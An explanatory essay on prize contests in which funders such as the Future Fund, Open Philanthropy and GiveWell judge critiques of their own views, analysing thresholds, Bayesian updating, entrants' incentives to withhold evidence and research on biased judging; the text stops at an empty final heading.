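# Critique Contests Judged by Their Sponsors: Can an Organization Reward Arguments That Change Its Own Mind?

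## How a sponsor-judged critique contest works

A sponsor-judged critique contest is a prize competition in which an organization pays for criticism of its own views or work and picks the winners itself. Three charitable funders announced such contests in 2022 and 2023. The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its estimates about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, followed with a smaller contest on the same subject. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities based on its estimates of how much good each donated dollar does, asked the public to find mistakes in those estimates.

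In all three contests, the party under criticism decides whether an argument has succeeded. Prizes work well when a valid solution is easy to verify, as *AI Safety Prizes*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. (The forum is the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.) Even a judge who hoped a new engine would fail can see whether it runs. But if an argument lowers a funder's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 15% to 7%, only the people who hold that estimate can observe the change. The contest therefore relies on self-assessed persuasion, meaning a judge's own report that an argument has changed the judge's mind, with no outside check. The judges also have something to lose. Nick Beckstead, who announced the Future Fund's prize, granted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people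 who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a field would admit that the spending was a mistake.

These contests follow much the same steps. The sponsor states a view, and entrants write about it, usually arguing against it. Someone screens the entries, the sponsor judges those that remain, and the winners receive prize money.

### What counts as a changed mind

The view at stake is often a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, read as the betting odds they would think fair. Beckstead published three credences. He gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by January 1, 2043, and a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 1, 2100. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transforms the economy as deeply as such systems would. He also gave a 15% chance that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity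 will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of AGI.

Beckstead described these figures as odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for the claim and betting against it, not as the output of a well-tested model. Someone with a 20% credence in AGI by 2043 would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then.

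An update is a change in a credence after new evidence or argument. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change the person's conclusion. Beckstead told entrants where to find some of his cruxes. His 15% figure largely followed a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, which argues from a chain of premises and assigns a probability to each. Beckstead wrote that he would probably update if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower, so an entrant could challenge one premise without disputing the rest of the report. The three credences were also cruxes for the Future Fund's budget, and Beckstead chose them because different answers would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

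A prize for changing a mind differs from a prize for good criticism. A judge can think a critique is excellent without changing her mind, because she had already accounted for the point or because it doesn't affect anything she has to decide. She can also change her mind a great deal because of a poor argument. The Future Fund offered separate prizes for the two. It offered $500,000 or more for an analysis that moved one of its credences to a prize threshold, the credence a sponsor must reach before a prize is due. It offered $200,000 for a critique that it came to regard as canonical, even if no threshold was crossed. It also offered $200,000 for a canonical reference work on any of the questions, which a writer who agreed with the fund could win too.

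Open Philanthropy combined both aims in one score. Its judges gave two-thirds of the weight to changes in their own beliefs and the rest to clarifying concepts, so an essay that clarified concepts perfectly but changed no judge's beliefs could score at most 3.3 out of 10. In GiveWell's "Change Our Mind" contest, a critique with no prospect of affecting GiveWell's funding could in principle still score 7 out of 10 for clarity, accuracy, importance and general impression.

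"Changing a mind" also covers more than a new best guess. Open Philanthropy (2023) listed three ways in which an essay could inform a member of its panel:

- It could move the panelist's central estimate.
- It could alter the shape of the panelist's probability distribution while the central estimate stayed put. A panelist might, for instance, keep the same credence in AGI by 2043 but shift more of it into the next few years, which would make some grants more urgent.
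- It could clarify a concept or identify a crux, so that the panelist saw better what research to fund next, with no credence moving at all.

The EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, held in the same period, used a similar standard. *Announcing a contest* counts becoming significantly more or less confident in something important as a change of mind.

### The rules of the three contests

The table gives the terms as Beckstead, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell (2022) set them before any judging.

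| | Future Fund, AI Worldview Prize (2022) | Open Philanthropy, AI Worldviews Contest (2023) | GiveWell, Change Our Mind Contest (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View open to challenge** | 15% for existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070; 20% for AGI by 2043; 60% for AGI by 2100 | Panelists' credences: about 5% to 50% for existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070; about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 | Existing cost-effectiveness analyses, preferably of six named programs |
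| **Entry period** | Three months, to December 23, 2022 | March 9 to May 31, 2023 | September 6 to October 31, 2022 |
| **Judges** | The Future Fund, with a panel of superforecasters as a check | Anonymous panel of the sponsor's staff | Two senior members of GiveWell's research staff |
| **Test** | Catastrophe: credence moves to 7% or 35%. AGI by 2043: to 10% or 45%. AGI by 2100: to 30%. Separate prizes for canonical or informative work | Changes a judge's beliefs (67%); clarifies concepts (33%) | Likely effect on funding (30%); importance (20%); overall impression (20%); clarity (15%); accuracy (15%) |
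| **Prizes** | $500,000 at a threshold; $1.5 million for moving either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75%; $200,000 for a canonical reference or critique; $50,000 for the three most informative analyses; $15,000 for the next three to ten | $225,000 in all: two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 | $60,000 in all: $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000, plus up to fifty participation prizes of $500 |

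The three sponsors gave their critics very different positions to argue against. Beckstead's numbers were exact, but a footnote described them as his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the fund's backers, and the fund decided whether to pay. Open Philanthropy published only the spread of its panel's credences. To agree with an essay arguing for a 30% chance of AGI by 2043, some panelists would have had to raise their estimates and others to lower them, and the author could not know which of them would read it. Open Philanthropy kept the panelists' names secret so that nobody would tailor an essay to one person's beliefs. It pointed entrants to its published research on AI as a fair guide to what the panel thought.

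GiveWell set the most concrete target, asking for critiques that implied a change of roughly 10% or more in the bottom-line estimate for a program. Because it publishes its cost-effectiveness analyses, a critic can often change an assumption and calculate the effect on the result. Anyone can check that calculation, but GiveWell's judges still have to decide whether the new assumption is better than the old one.

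The contest's clear rules also narrowed its scope. GiveWell excluded suggestions of programs it had not yet investigated, changes of presentation that would not alter a conclusion, and changes to a figure that rested on intuition alone. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose critique of GiveWell's deworming estimates had helped to inspire the contest, objected in the comments on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand, 2022). His institute had long argued for measuring charities by people's own reports of their well-being, which could reorder GiveWell's priorities, and he thought the rules excluded that argument. He wrote that GiveWell was asking people to "check your working" and not to change its mind. Isabel Arjmand, GiveWell's special projects officer, replied that narrow critiques were easier to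 compare with the available staff and more likely to affect the large grants due at the end of the year. Both points hold. A contest can be easy to judge because it leaves out the disagreements that are hard to judge, and those may be the ones that affect the most money.

### Screening and judging

Before entries can be judged, someone has to decide which ones to read. The Future Fund did not plan to read them all. Beckstead expected a large prize to go to work that its author had published, that drew a lot of favorable attention, and that people the fund trusted had then passed along to it. A critic would therefore have to impress those people before reaching the fund. Beckstead expected the fund to then engage seriously with the work, probably talk to the author, and change its mind. The fund would not explain why it had passed over any particular entry.

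Open Philanthropy and GiveWell promised to look at every entry. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), one or two judges first read each essay without knowing who wrote it, to decide whether it was a good-faith entry. The essay had to be at least 500 words, answer the question, engage critically with the academic literature, and not be computer-generated. A second round cut the field to at least 24 finalists, and the judges chose the six winners in a third. At GiveWell, a staff member checked eligibility, and if more than 25 entries qualified, the two judges narrowed the field to 25.

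Both Open Philanthropy's rules and GiveWell's terms excluded any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill" of the sponsor, and let the sponsor decide which entries did. This seems to be stock legal wording, since the same list bars obscenity and harassment. Taken literally, though, it could exclude much of what the contests asked for. A well-supported finding that GiveWell had misdirected millions of dollars, for example, would surely do its reputation some harm.

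In all three contests the sponsor's decision was final. The Future Fund allowed no appeals, could split a prize among entries that together met a condition, and could refuse to reward work it thought dangerous to publish, even if the work was persuasive. Outsiders had a say only through the panel of superforecasters, who could recommend prizes for entrants the fund had passed over. Superforecasters are people picked for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions.

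### Why the sponsors judged for themselves

The sponsors defended this arrangement by saying that they were buying information for their own use. Beckstead wrote that the Future Fund did not intend its verdicts to carry authority for anyone else. It focused on its own probabilities because it thought it would learn the most that way. It offered large prizes partly because a better answer could save it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars, and partly to test whether prizes could bring out useful knowledge at all.

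In the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement, the philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel of judges, saying that the organization's views on AI were strong and unusual. Jason Schukraft replied for Open Philanthropy that it had considered outside judges but decided against them, because it hoped the submissions would update its own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. Another commenter argued that if a judge held quite different convictions, an entrant could win with arguments that persuaded that judge but not Open Philanthropy, which would then have learned nothing it could use.

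GiveWell's motives were practical too. It timed the contest to consider the entries before its year-end funding decisions, and it wanted readers who knew its analyses in detail. It also saw the contest as a way to find staff, and told entrants that it might invite those who wrote outstanding entries to apply for jobs.

Letting the sponsor judge makes sense when it wants to know which arguments would change its decisions, because the people who make those decisions are best placed to say. The case for it is weaker if the sponsor, or anyone watching, treats the outcome as evidence that the sponsor's views are right. If no argument persuades the judges, that is equally consistent with the sponsor having been right and with the judges being unable to recognize a good objection.

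### The collapse of the Future Fund prize, and later contests

The Future Fund never reached a verdict because FTX failed in November 2022, while the contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned in an open letter, writing that it looked as if the fund would be unable to honor many of its grant commitments, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

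Open Philanthropy (2022) launched its own contest soon afterwards, partly so that the work people had already put into their entries would not be wasted. It described the contest as a new one with the same spirit and purpose, but with less prize money, different judges and a different definition of winning. It accepted anything first published on or after September 23, 2022, so Future Fund entrants could submit what they had. It dropped the fixed thresholds and committed to awarding six prizes whether or not any credence changed, which removed the sponsor's financial reason to stay unpersuaded. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions when he announced the winners in September 2023. GiveWell had received 49 entries and paid something for each, according to Arjmand's *The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*.

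The idea has since reappeared on a smaller scale. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, released "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. On its *About Us* page, the project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in the work, $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. As the offer is worded, the authors judge whether their own minds have changed, just as the Future Fund did. The $250 minimum is 1/2,000 of the fund's threshold prize.

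The project also invited skeptics to bet against it. It does not judge these bets, so a skeptic can win without persuading it, but only after waiting years for the result. AI Futures Project's roundup of reactions to *AI 2027* lists two confirmed bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit bet $800 against the project's $100 that the scenario will prove less accurate than an earlier forecast by its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Some subset of three named outsiders and the three leading AI systems at the time will judge that bet, based on the record as of April 2028.

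## How a change of mind is measured and priced

The Future Fund stated its prize thresholds in percentage points, but the evidence needed to move a judge by one point depends on where she starts. Moving her from 50% to 51% takes very little evidence, while moving her from 99% to 100% takes proof. In the comments on *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, by Beckstead and colleagues (2022), Nathan Young proposed that the fund meet its winners in person and pay them again if they could shift its credences by the same amount a second time. He added that the "same amount" could not mean percentage points, because a judge who had gone from 90% to 99% would have to go to 108%.

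Odds avoid the problem. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

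new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The fund's upper threshold for catastrophe, 35%, corresponds to odds of 0.35/0.65, or about 0.538. Dividing 0.538 by 0.176 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. The table gives this ratio for every threshold.

| Claim and starting credence | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 (15%) | 35% | 3.1 for | $500,000 |
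| | 75% | 17 for | $1.5 million |
| | 7% | 2.3 against | $500,000 |
| | 3% | 5.7 against | $1.5 million |
| AGI by 2043 (20%) | 45% | 3.3 for | $500,000 |
| | 75% | 12 for | $1.5 million |
| | 10% | 2.3 against | $500,000 |
| | 3% | 8.1 against | $1.5 million |
| AGI by 2100 (60%) | 30% | 3.5 against | $500,000 |

Each $500,000 threshold requires a likelihood ratio between about 2.3 and 3.5. A medical test has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it. That would be a fairly poor test, so by this measure the fund was not asking for much. But an essay seldom reports a new observation, so its reader has to guess, without experimental data, how likely it is that someone could produce an argument this good if the claim were false.

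Beckstead's 15% largely followed Carlsmith's 2021 report, which multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises and so gave entrants specific premises to dispute. If Beckstead had applied the chain mechanically, an entrant who persuaded him to halve the probability of one premise would have lowered his estimate to 7.5%, still just above the lower threshold. An entrant who persuaded him to double one would have raised it to 30%, still below the upper threshold.

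An essay could also reach a threshold while teaching the fund very little. The commenter TruePath pointed out that if a nuclear war is fairly likely before 2070, and AI systems help run the world's militaries by then, AGI will probably have played some part in causing the war. An essay could use that argument to raise the probability of a catastrophe "from AGI" on a technicality. Another commenter, Emrik, noted that a cheap, working method of keeping advanced AI under control would lower the fund's credence in catastrophe. Its inventor could win the prize without showing that the fund had ever been mistaken.

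### What a judge who reasons well should expect

Suppose researchers are about to run a test for early signs that AI systems will escape human control. The fund thinks the test has a 40% chance of showing a warning sign if catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it is not. If the fund's credence in catastrophe starts at 15%, it should expect to see the sign about 10% of the time. Its credence should rise to about 59% if the sign appears and fall to about 10% if it does not. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is exactly 15%.

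The same is true of any test. With H for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A judge who expects new evidence to leave her, on average, more confident should become more confident now. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence, and the reference page of that title on the discussion forum LessWrong also gives its textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

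The principle constrains only the average update, so it allows predictions about the direction of an update, though people often misread it as forbidding them. Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay, gives the example of a reader who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise, but the rise will be only one point, and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points balances it. Likewise, the fund could reasonably have predicted that the contest would probably lower its 15% credence slightly, as long as it allowed for a small chance of a large rise. It could not reasonably have predicted a fall on average.

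Carlsmith infers from this that a judge should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that her credence will grow x-fold. If she did, her average future credence would exceed her present one even if it fell to zero in every other case. A judge at 15% should therefore see at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, and at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 75%.

If the judge goes on learning in small steps until her credence reaches either 35% or 7%, the answer is exact. Call the chance that she reaches 35% first q. The average must stay at 15%, so

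0.35q + 0.07(1 − q) = 0.15

and q = 0.08/0.28, or about 29%. The other 71% is the chance that she reaches 7% first. The $500,000 thresholds for AGI by 2043 happen to give the same split. So if somebody was going to collect a prize in this way, Beckstead should have thought it about two and a half times as likely to be someone arguing for less risk as someone arguing for more.

But a three-month contest may end long before a judge's credence reaches either threshold. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to estimate how much movement to expect. It measures a judge's uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty, and her movement as the sum of the squares of her changes in credence. For a judge who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. At 15%, her uncertainty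 is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. For her to be sure of reaching 7% or 35%, expected movement has to be the product of the distances to those thresholds, 0.08 × 0.20, or 0.016. A contest certain to trigger one of the two thresholds would therefore have to remove, on average, about an eighth of the fund's initial uncertainty about the question.

That is a lot to expect from a few months of essays. If the fund had expected the entries to resolve 1% of its uncertainty, the chance of reaching either threshold would have been at most about 20%, by a standard inequality. So a contest that changes nobody's mind is not enough to show that the judge is closed-minded. Augenblick and Rabin reach a similar result about their statistical test. It can show that someone changes her mind too much, but a single series of very small changes can never prove that she is violating Bayes' rule. Setting a lower limit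 on movement requires observing several series that end with the truth becoming known, which nobody can yet do for an AI catastrophe.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters, who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasters changed their credences about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. This result may not carry over to a funder judging criticism of its own strategy, because the questions had answers within a few years and presumably few of the forecasters had budgets that depended on them. But it does show that a judge who changes their mind a lot isn't necessarily judging well.

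### Thresholds against pay per bit

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to the thresholds themselves in the comments on the announcement. For example, two entries could each double the odds of catastrophe, the first raising the fund's estimate from 15% to 26% and the second from 26% to 41%. Only the second crosses the 35% threshold, so on a strict reading of the rules, its author collects $500,000 and the first author gets nothing for equally strong evidence. If the fund had read the entries in the opposite order, the other author would have won the prize.

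Two entries can also cancel each other out. If one doubles the odds and the other halves them, the odds return to where they started and neither author wins, although the fund has learned something from both. Sempere added that most people value a 10% chance of a large prize much less than a certain payment of a tenth of the amount, so a contest that pays only at thresholds gets less effort for its money.

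Beckstead and colleagues had left themselves room to deal with such cases. The fund could, at its discretion, split a prize or award intermediate sums for intermediate updates. It could use that discretion to correct an unfair result afterward, but this is less helpful to someone deciding whether to spend a month on an essay, who cannot know what partial credit will be worth.

Sempere proposed paying a fixed sum "per bit" instead. A bit usually means a doubling or halving of the odds, and the number of bits in a piece of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Moving from 15% to 35% takes 1.6 bits, so the fund was offering about $311,000 per bit for that update. At that rate, each of the two authors above would receive $311,000, whichever essay came first. The fund offered the most per bit for evidence that it had been worrying too much, at about $407,000 for a fall to 7%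 and about $597,000 for a fall to 3%.

Paying by the bit gives the same result in any reading order only if the entries are independent. When two essays make overlapping arguments, the one the judge reads first gets the credit for whatever they share. The fund would also have to measure small updates, and Beckstead said one reason to reward only large updates was that small ones are hard to recognize.

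Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They saw this in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If contest judges behave the same way, paying by the bit would overpay for essays with weak evidence, and requiring a minimum change in belief would deny prizes to some essays that deserved them.

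### What an update is worth to the sponsor

Owen Cotton-Barratt answered Sempere that an update that goes a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker as one that goes all the way. A small shift in probability changes only a small fraction of the funder's decisions and improves those only slightly, so the value of an update grows roughly with the square of its size.

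He illustrated this with a funder who puts the chance that advanced AI will arrive soon at 50% and the chance that it will arrive late at 50%, and who splits its money equally between projects suited to each case. If the funder raises its estimate for early arrival to 51%, it moves 1% of its money to the projects suited to early arrival. That money does around 1% more good than before, so the whole budget does about 0.01% more good. If the funder raises its estimate to 60% instead, it moves 10% of its money, and that money does around 10% more good. The whole budget then does about 1% more good, which is a hundred times the benefit from an update ten times as large.

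Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this example assumes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money spent on a cause adds the same benefit. He agreed that the squared relationship applies more widely, and Cotton-Barratt thought that for small shifts it requires only that returns change smoothly. It fails where a funder faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to close a program, because an update can then be worth nothing until it changes the decision.

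If value does grow with the square of the change, the Future Fund was right to concentrate its money on large changes, but its prizes followed that rule only loosely. A move from 15% to 75% is three times as large as a move from 15% to 35%, so it should be worth about nine times as much, and the fund offered three times as much. The rule also doesn't justify a sharp cutoff. A move from 15% to 34% would be worth about 90% as much as a move to 35%, but it would earn nothing without a discretionary award.

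The same rule makes it harder to divide the credit. Of the two essays that each double the odds, the first moves the fund 11 points and the second 15. Squaring each change and adding the results gives only about half the value of the full 26-point change, and the other half exists only because both essays arrived. Cotton-Barratt suggested setting the total prize by the total update and then deciding how much each entry had contributed, so that authors would gain nothing by splitting or combining their arguments.

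The critic may value small updates more than the sponsor does. Finnveden imagined an observer who puts the probability of early arrival at 60% while the funder puts it at 50%. To the observer, the funder's move from 50% to 51% corrects the worst of a bad allocation, and Finnveden guessed that it might be worth ten times as much to the observer as to the funder. The last point, from 59% to 60%, hardly matters. So a critic who thinks a sponsor is badly mistaken has reason to value a partial success that the sponsor's prize schedule doesn't reward.

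Sempere accepted that large shifts could be far more valuable, but he thought that what a funder values most and what it should reward were separate questions. He also thought that rewarding information would produce fewer odd results than rewarding changed minds. Cotton-Barratt had already allowed that a funder might reasonably pay to be better informed even when no present decision changes. I think the numbers support a compromise, with modest payments for useful information and much larger ones for updates that move the budget. The Future Fund partly did this by setting minimum awards for the most informative entries.

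A budget also depends on numbers other than a credence. Michael Dickens commented that it would be very hard to move the fund's 15% down to 1.5%, but that it might be much easier to persuade the fund that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it had assumed, which would reduce the good done by each dollar just as much. The thresholds covered only changes in credence. Beckstead replied that the fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. David Johnston raised a related difficulty, that two judges can hold the same credence when only one of them has learned anything about what to fund. One may be at 50% because she has no idea, while the other gives even odds to a specific theory of how AI becomes dangerous.

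### One-sided evidence and confirming arguments

Thresholds also give an entrant a reason to leave out evidence. Suppose she has found one piece of evidence that quadruples the odds of catastrophe and another that halves them. If she reports both, the odds double and the fund's estimate rises to 26%, which is short of the threshold, so she wins nothing. If she reports only the first, the estimate rises to 41% and the fund owes her $500,000.

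A rival could publish the missing evidence, but the thresholds would give him little reason to. Bringing the fund back from 41% to 26% would correct its mistake but would not reach a threshold. To win $500,000 for lowering the credence, he would have to push it from 41% to 7%, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 9.4 against, compared with the 3.1 that the first entrant needed.

Sempere also raised this problem and linked to a proposed remedy. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace (2014) imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question and knows an informant with plenty of evidence. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real but cannot tell what the informant is holding back, so the informant can probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show.

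Grace suggests paying the informant every time the buyer changes her mind within a set period. The informant might first collect a payment by showing evidence that persuades the buyer to answer yes. If the rest of his evidence would persuade her to answer no, he can collect again by revealing it. His most profitable strategy therefore leaves her with the answer that all his evidence supports, though he may still withhold evidence that would not change the result. The buyer could cheat by denying that she has changed her mind, so Grace would tie her stated belief to an action or a bet.

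Unlike this arrangement, the Future Fund's contest asked for probabilities, dealt with many authors, and did not promise another payment each time the fund's credence crossed back over a line. Sempere thought that paying for each shift would encourage an author to present evidence on both sides. That works only if the judge counts the shifts separately. In the example above, the entrant has two bits of evidence for catastrophe and one against. Paying for all three would reward her for disclosing everything, but if the judge paid for the net change, she would be paid for only one bit and would do better to hide the evidence against.

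A sponsor that pays only for changes in its view underpays entrants who argue that the view is right. The researchers with the warning-sign test would win $500,000 if they found the sign, because the fund would move from 15% to 59%, but if they ran the test equally well and found no sign, the fund would move only to 10% and they would miss the threshold. Charlie Dougherty compared this to the bias toward publishing new claims over confirmations of earlier work. He suggested a prize for an argument that supports the sponsor's view better than the sponsor's own reasons do.

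Confirming an estimate can also change decisions. A commenter named Pablo observed that an analysis supporting the fund's estimates could make them more resilient, meaning less likely to shift with new evidence. A funder with a resilient estimate of 15% might give away more of its money now, since it would expect to learn less by waiting, and might see less reason to run more contests. Its betting odds would stay the same, so a prize based on them would record no change.

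Beckstead called this a reasonable comment. He answered that a prize for resilience would have complicated the contest, and that seeing the best arguments for quite different views was the main thing that would make the fund's views more robust. The fund's $200,000 prize for a canonical reference reduced the bias, but it required a work important enough to become the standard treatment of a question, so a careful check that found the fund's estimate about right would rarely qualify.

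### Whose belief has to move

These calculations assume a single credence, which an organization does not have. Its staff disagree, and its budget reflects a mixture of their views, their bosses' views and its funders' views. The Future Fund avoided this problem by using Beckstead's own numbers. Guy Raveh objected in the comments that it was odd to offer so large a prize for changing one person's views. Unless Beckstead controlled all the fund's money, Raveh wrote, entrants should also be trying to convince the other managers and trustees.

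Open Philanthropy instead let its panelists keep their separate views, so a single essay might have to raise some panelists' credences and lower others'. To agree with an essay that puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, a panelist at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of catastrophe, while a panelist at 50% needs a ratio of 4 against it.

One essay can, without contradicting itself, contain an argument for risk that the panelist at 5% may never have considered and an argument for safety that the panelist at 50% may have missed.

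Even when an argument is equally strong evidence for every reader, how far it moves their probabilities depends on where they start. Evidence that triples the odds moves one panelist from 5% to about 14% and another from 50% to 75%. The two updates are equal in bits, but the second is nearly three times as large in percentage points, so a panel that scored essays by percentage-point change would give more weight to panelists who began closer to the middle.

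Averaging the panel's credences can completely hide a change of mind. Suppose four judges start at 5%, 10%, 15% and 50%, and an essay persuades them all to adopt 20%. All four have changed their minds, but the average is still 20%. Under Future Fund-style thresholds on that average, the author would win nothing. Open Philanthropy's criteria counted changes in a judge's beliefs and did not require the judges to move in the same direction, so the same essay could have won first prize under them.

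## Whether the sponsor's verdict can be trusted, and what outside judges add

Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants "could reasonably doubt" that the Future Fund would admit to a costly mistake. A sponsor's verdict can go wrong in three ways: the judge may be unmoved by a good argument, change her mind without saying so, or say that an essay changed her mind when it did not.

### Why a judge might get it wrong

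An honest judge can still miss a good argument. A judge who has spent years making grants in a field has colleagues there, a reputation that depends on it, and practiced answers to the usual objections. If the critic is right, some of the grants she is proudest of did no good. She therefore has reasons to look harder for flaws in the critic's essay than in one that agrees with her.

A sponsor might deliberately hide a change of mind to avoid paying the prize or to avoid embarrassment. A Future Fund judge whose credence in catastrophe had fallen to 7% could have saved the fund $500,000 by reporting 8%, but that sum was small next to the budget at stake, so embarrassment would probably have been the stronger motive. A sponsor can also use an argument without crediting it. Open Philanthropy's rules gave it a permanent right to use the ideas in every entry, including the losing ones, for its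 own research without payment.

A sponsor that wants a reputation for openness has the opposite temptation, to exaggerate how much it learned. Open Philanthropy had promised to award all six of its prizes, so winning one didn't prove that an essay had changed anyone's mind. An essay could win $50,000 simply because the others had done even less to change anyone's beliefs.

Still, a sponsor that directs large sums loses by staying wrong. This incentive works better against some failures than others. A judge who has privately changed her mind has good reason to redirect the money, which she can do without announcing anything. But the incentive puts no such pressure on a judge who was never persuaded, because she thinks the money is already going to the right place.

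The incentive is also stronger for the organization than for its staff. Dropping a program that doesn't work helps a funder's mission, but the people who ran the program may lose their jobs. Open Philanthropy reduced this conflict somewhat by choosing panelists from its global health team as well as the team that worked on long-term risks.

### Experiments on judging unwelcome evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people judge evidence against their own views. The researchers recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not.

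The two studies also used different methods. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. The researchers swapped which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their view was better conducted and more convincing. After reading both studies, students on each side said they held their original view more strongly.

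Trained reviewers behave similarly. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent different versions of one manuscript to 75 reviewers for a psychology journal. The procedure was the same in every version, but the results supported the reviewers' presumed theoretical outlook, contradicted it, were mixed, or were missing. Reviewers rated the method more highly when the results supported their outlook, and were much more likely to notice an accidental error in the manuscript when the results did not. Even reviewers who read the same version often disagreed about its quality.

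Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested graduate students in the sciences and then surveyed practicing scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both the students and the scientists rated research reports higher when the reports agreed with what they already believed. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. This suggests a sponsor could reduce bias by asking its judges narrow questions about an essay before asking for an overall verdict.

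Koehler also argued that the pattern may be partly defensible. Someone who sees a thermometer reading 90 degrees in a snowstorm should suspect the thermometer. Similarly, a reader with good reasons for a belief should think a study that contradicts it is somewhat more likely to be flawed.

But this reasoning can go wrong if a judge uses her prior belief twice. Suppose she has a 15% credence in catastrophe and reads a study that she thinks is 80% likely to be sound. A sound study always gives the right answer, and an unsound one is right half the time. The study concludes that catastrophe is coming. By Bayes' rule, her credence in catastrophe should rise to about 61%, and her confidence that the study is sound should fall to about 55%. So she is right to trust the study less because of its conclusion. But if she first lowered her confidence in the study to 55% and then used that figure to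 update her 15% credence, she would be counting her prior twice and would reach only about 38%. An observer who knew only that she had marked the study down could not tell whether she had made this mistake.

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that unwelcome evidence makes people more extreme. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller, McHoskey and colleagues again found that people preferred the study that agreed with them. But the hardening appeared mainly when the researchers asked people how their views had changed, and was much weaker when they compared people's views before and after. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned Americans to read evidence on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. On average, people moved toward the evidence they read, even when it went against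 their original view.

Judges in a critique contest will therefore probably underrate an unwelcome essay but still move partway toward its conclusion. Under the Future Fund's rules, though, a partial shift was not enough to earn a threshold prize. An essay strong enough to move a fair judge from 15% to 35% would move a judge who gave it half its proper weight, measured in bits, only to about 24%.

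The result from Miller and colleagues suggests that people are poor at judging how their own opinions have changed, which is a particular problem when judges assess whether they were persuaded. An older experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), suggests the same. They asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children between schools to achieve racial integration, and later placed them in discussions with someone who had prepared persuasive arguments for the other side. Many students changed their minds, then recalled their original opinion as being close to their new one. A contest judge who did the same would sincerely tell an entrant that she had already agreed with the entrant's argument.

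A sponsor can guard against misremembering its starting views by having each judge write down her credences before she opens the entries and again after she has read them. The Future Fund's published figures would have protected it from this mistake, but the range Open Philanthropy published does not let an outsider track how any one judge's credences changed.

### What the sponsors' discretion meant in practice

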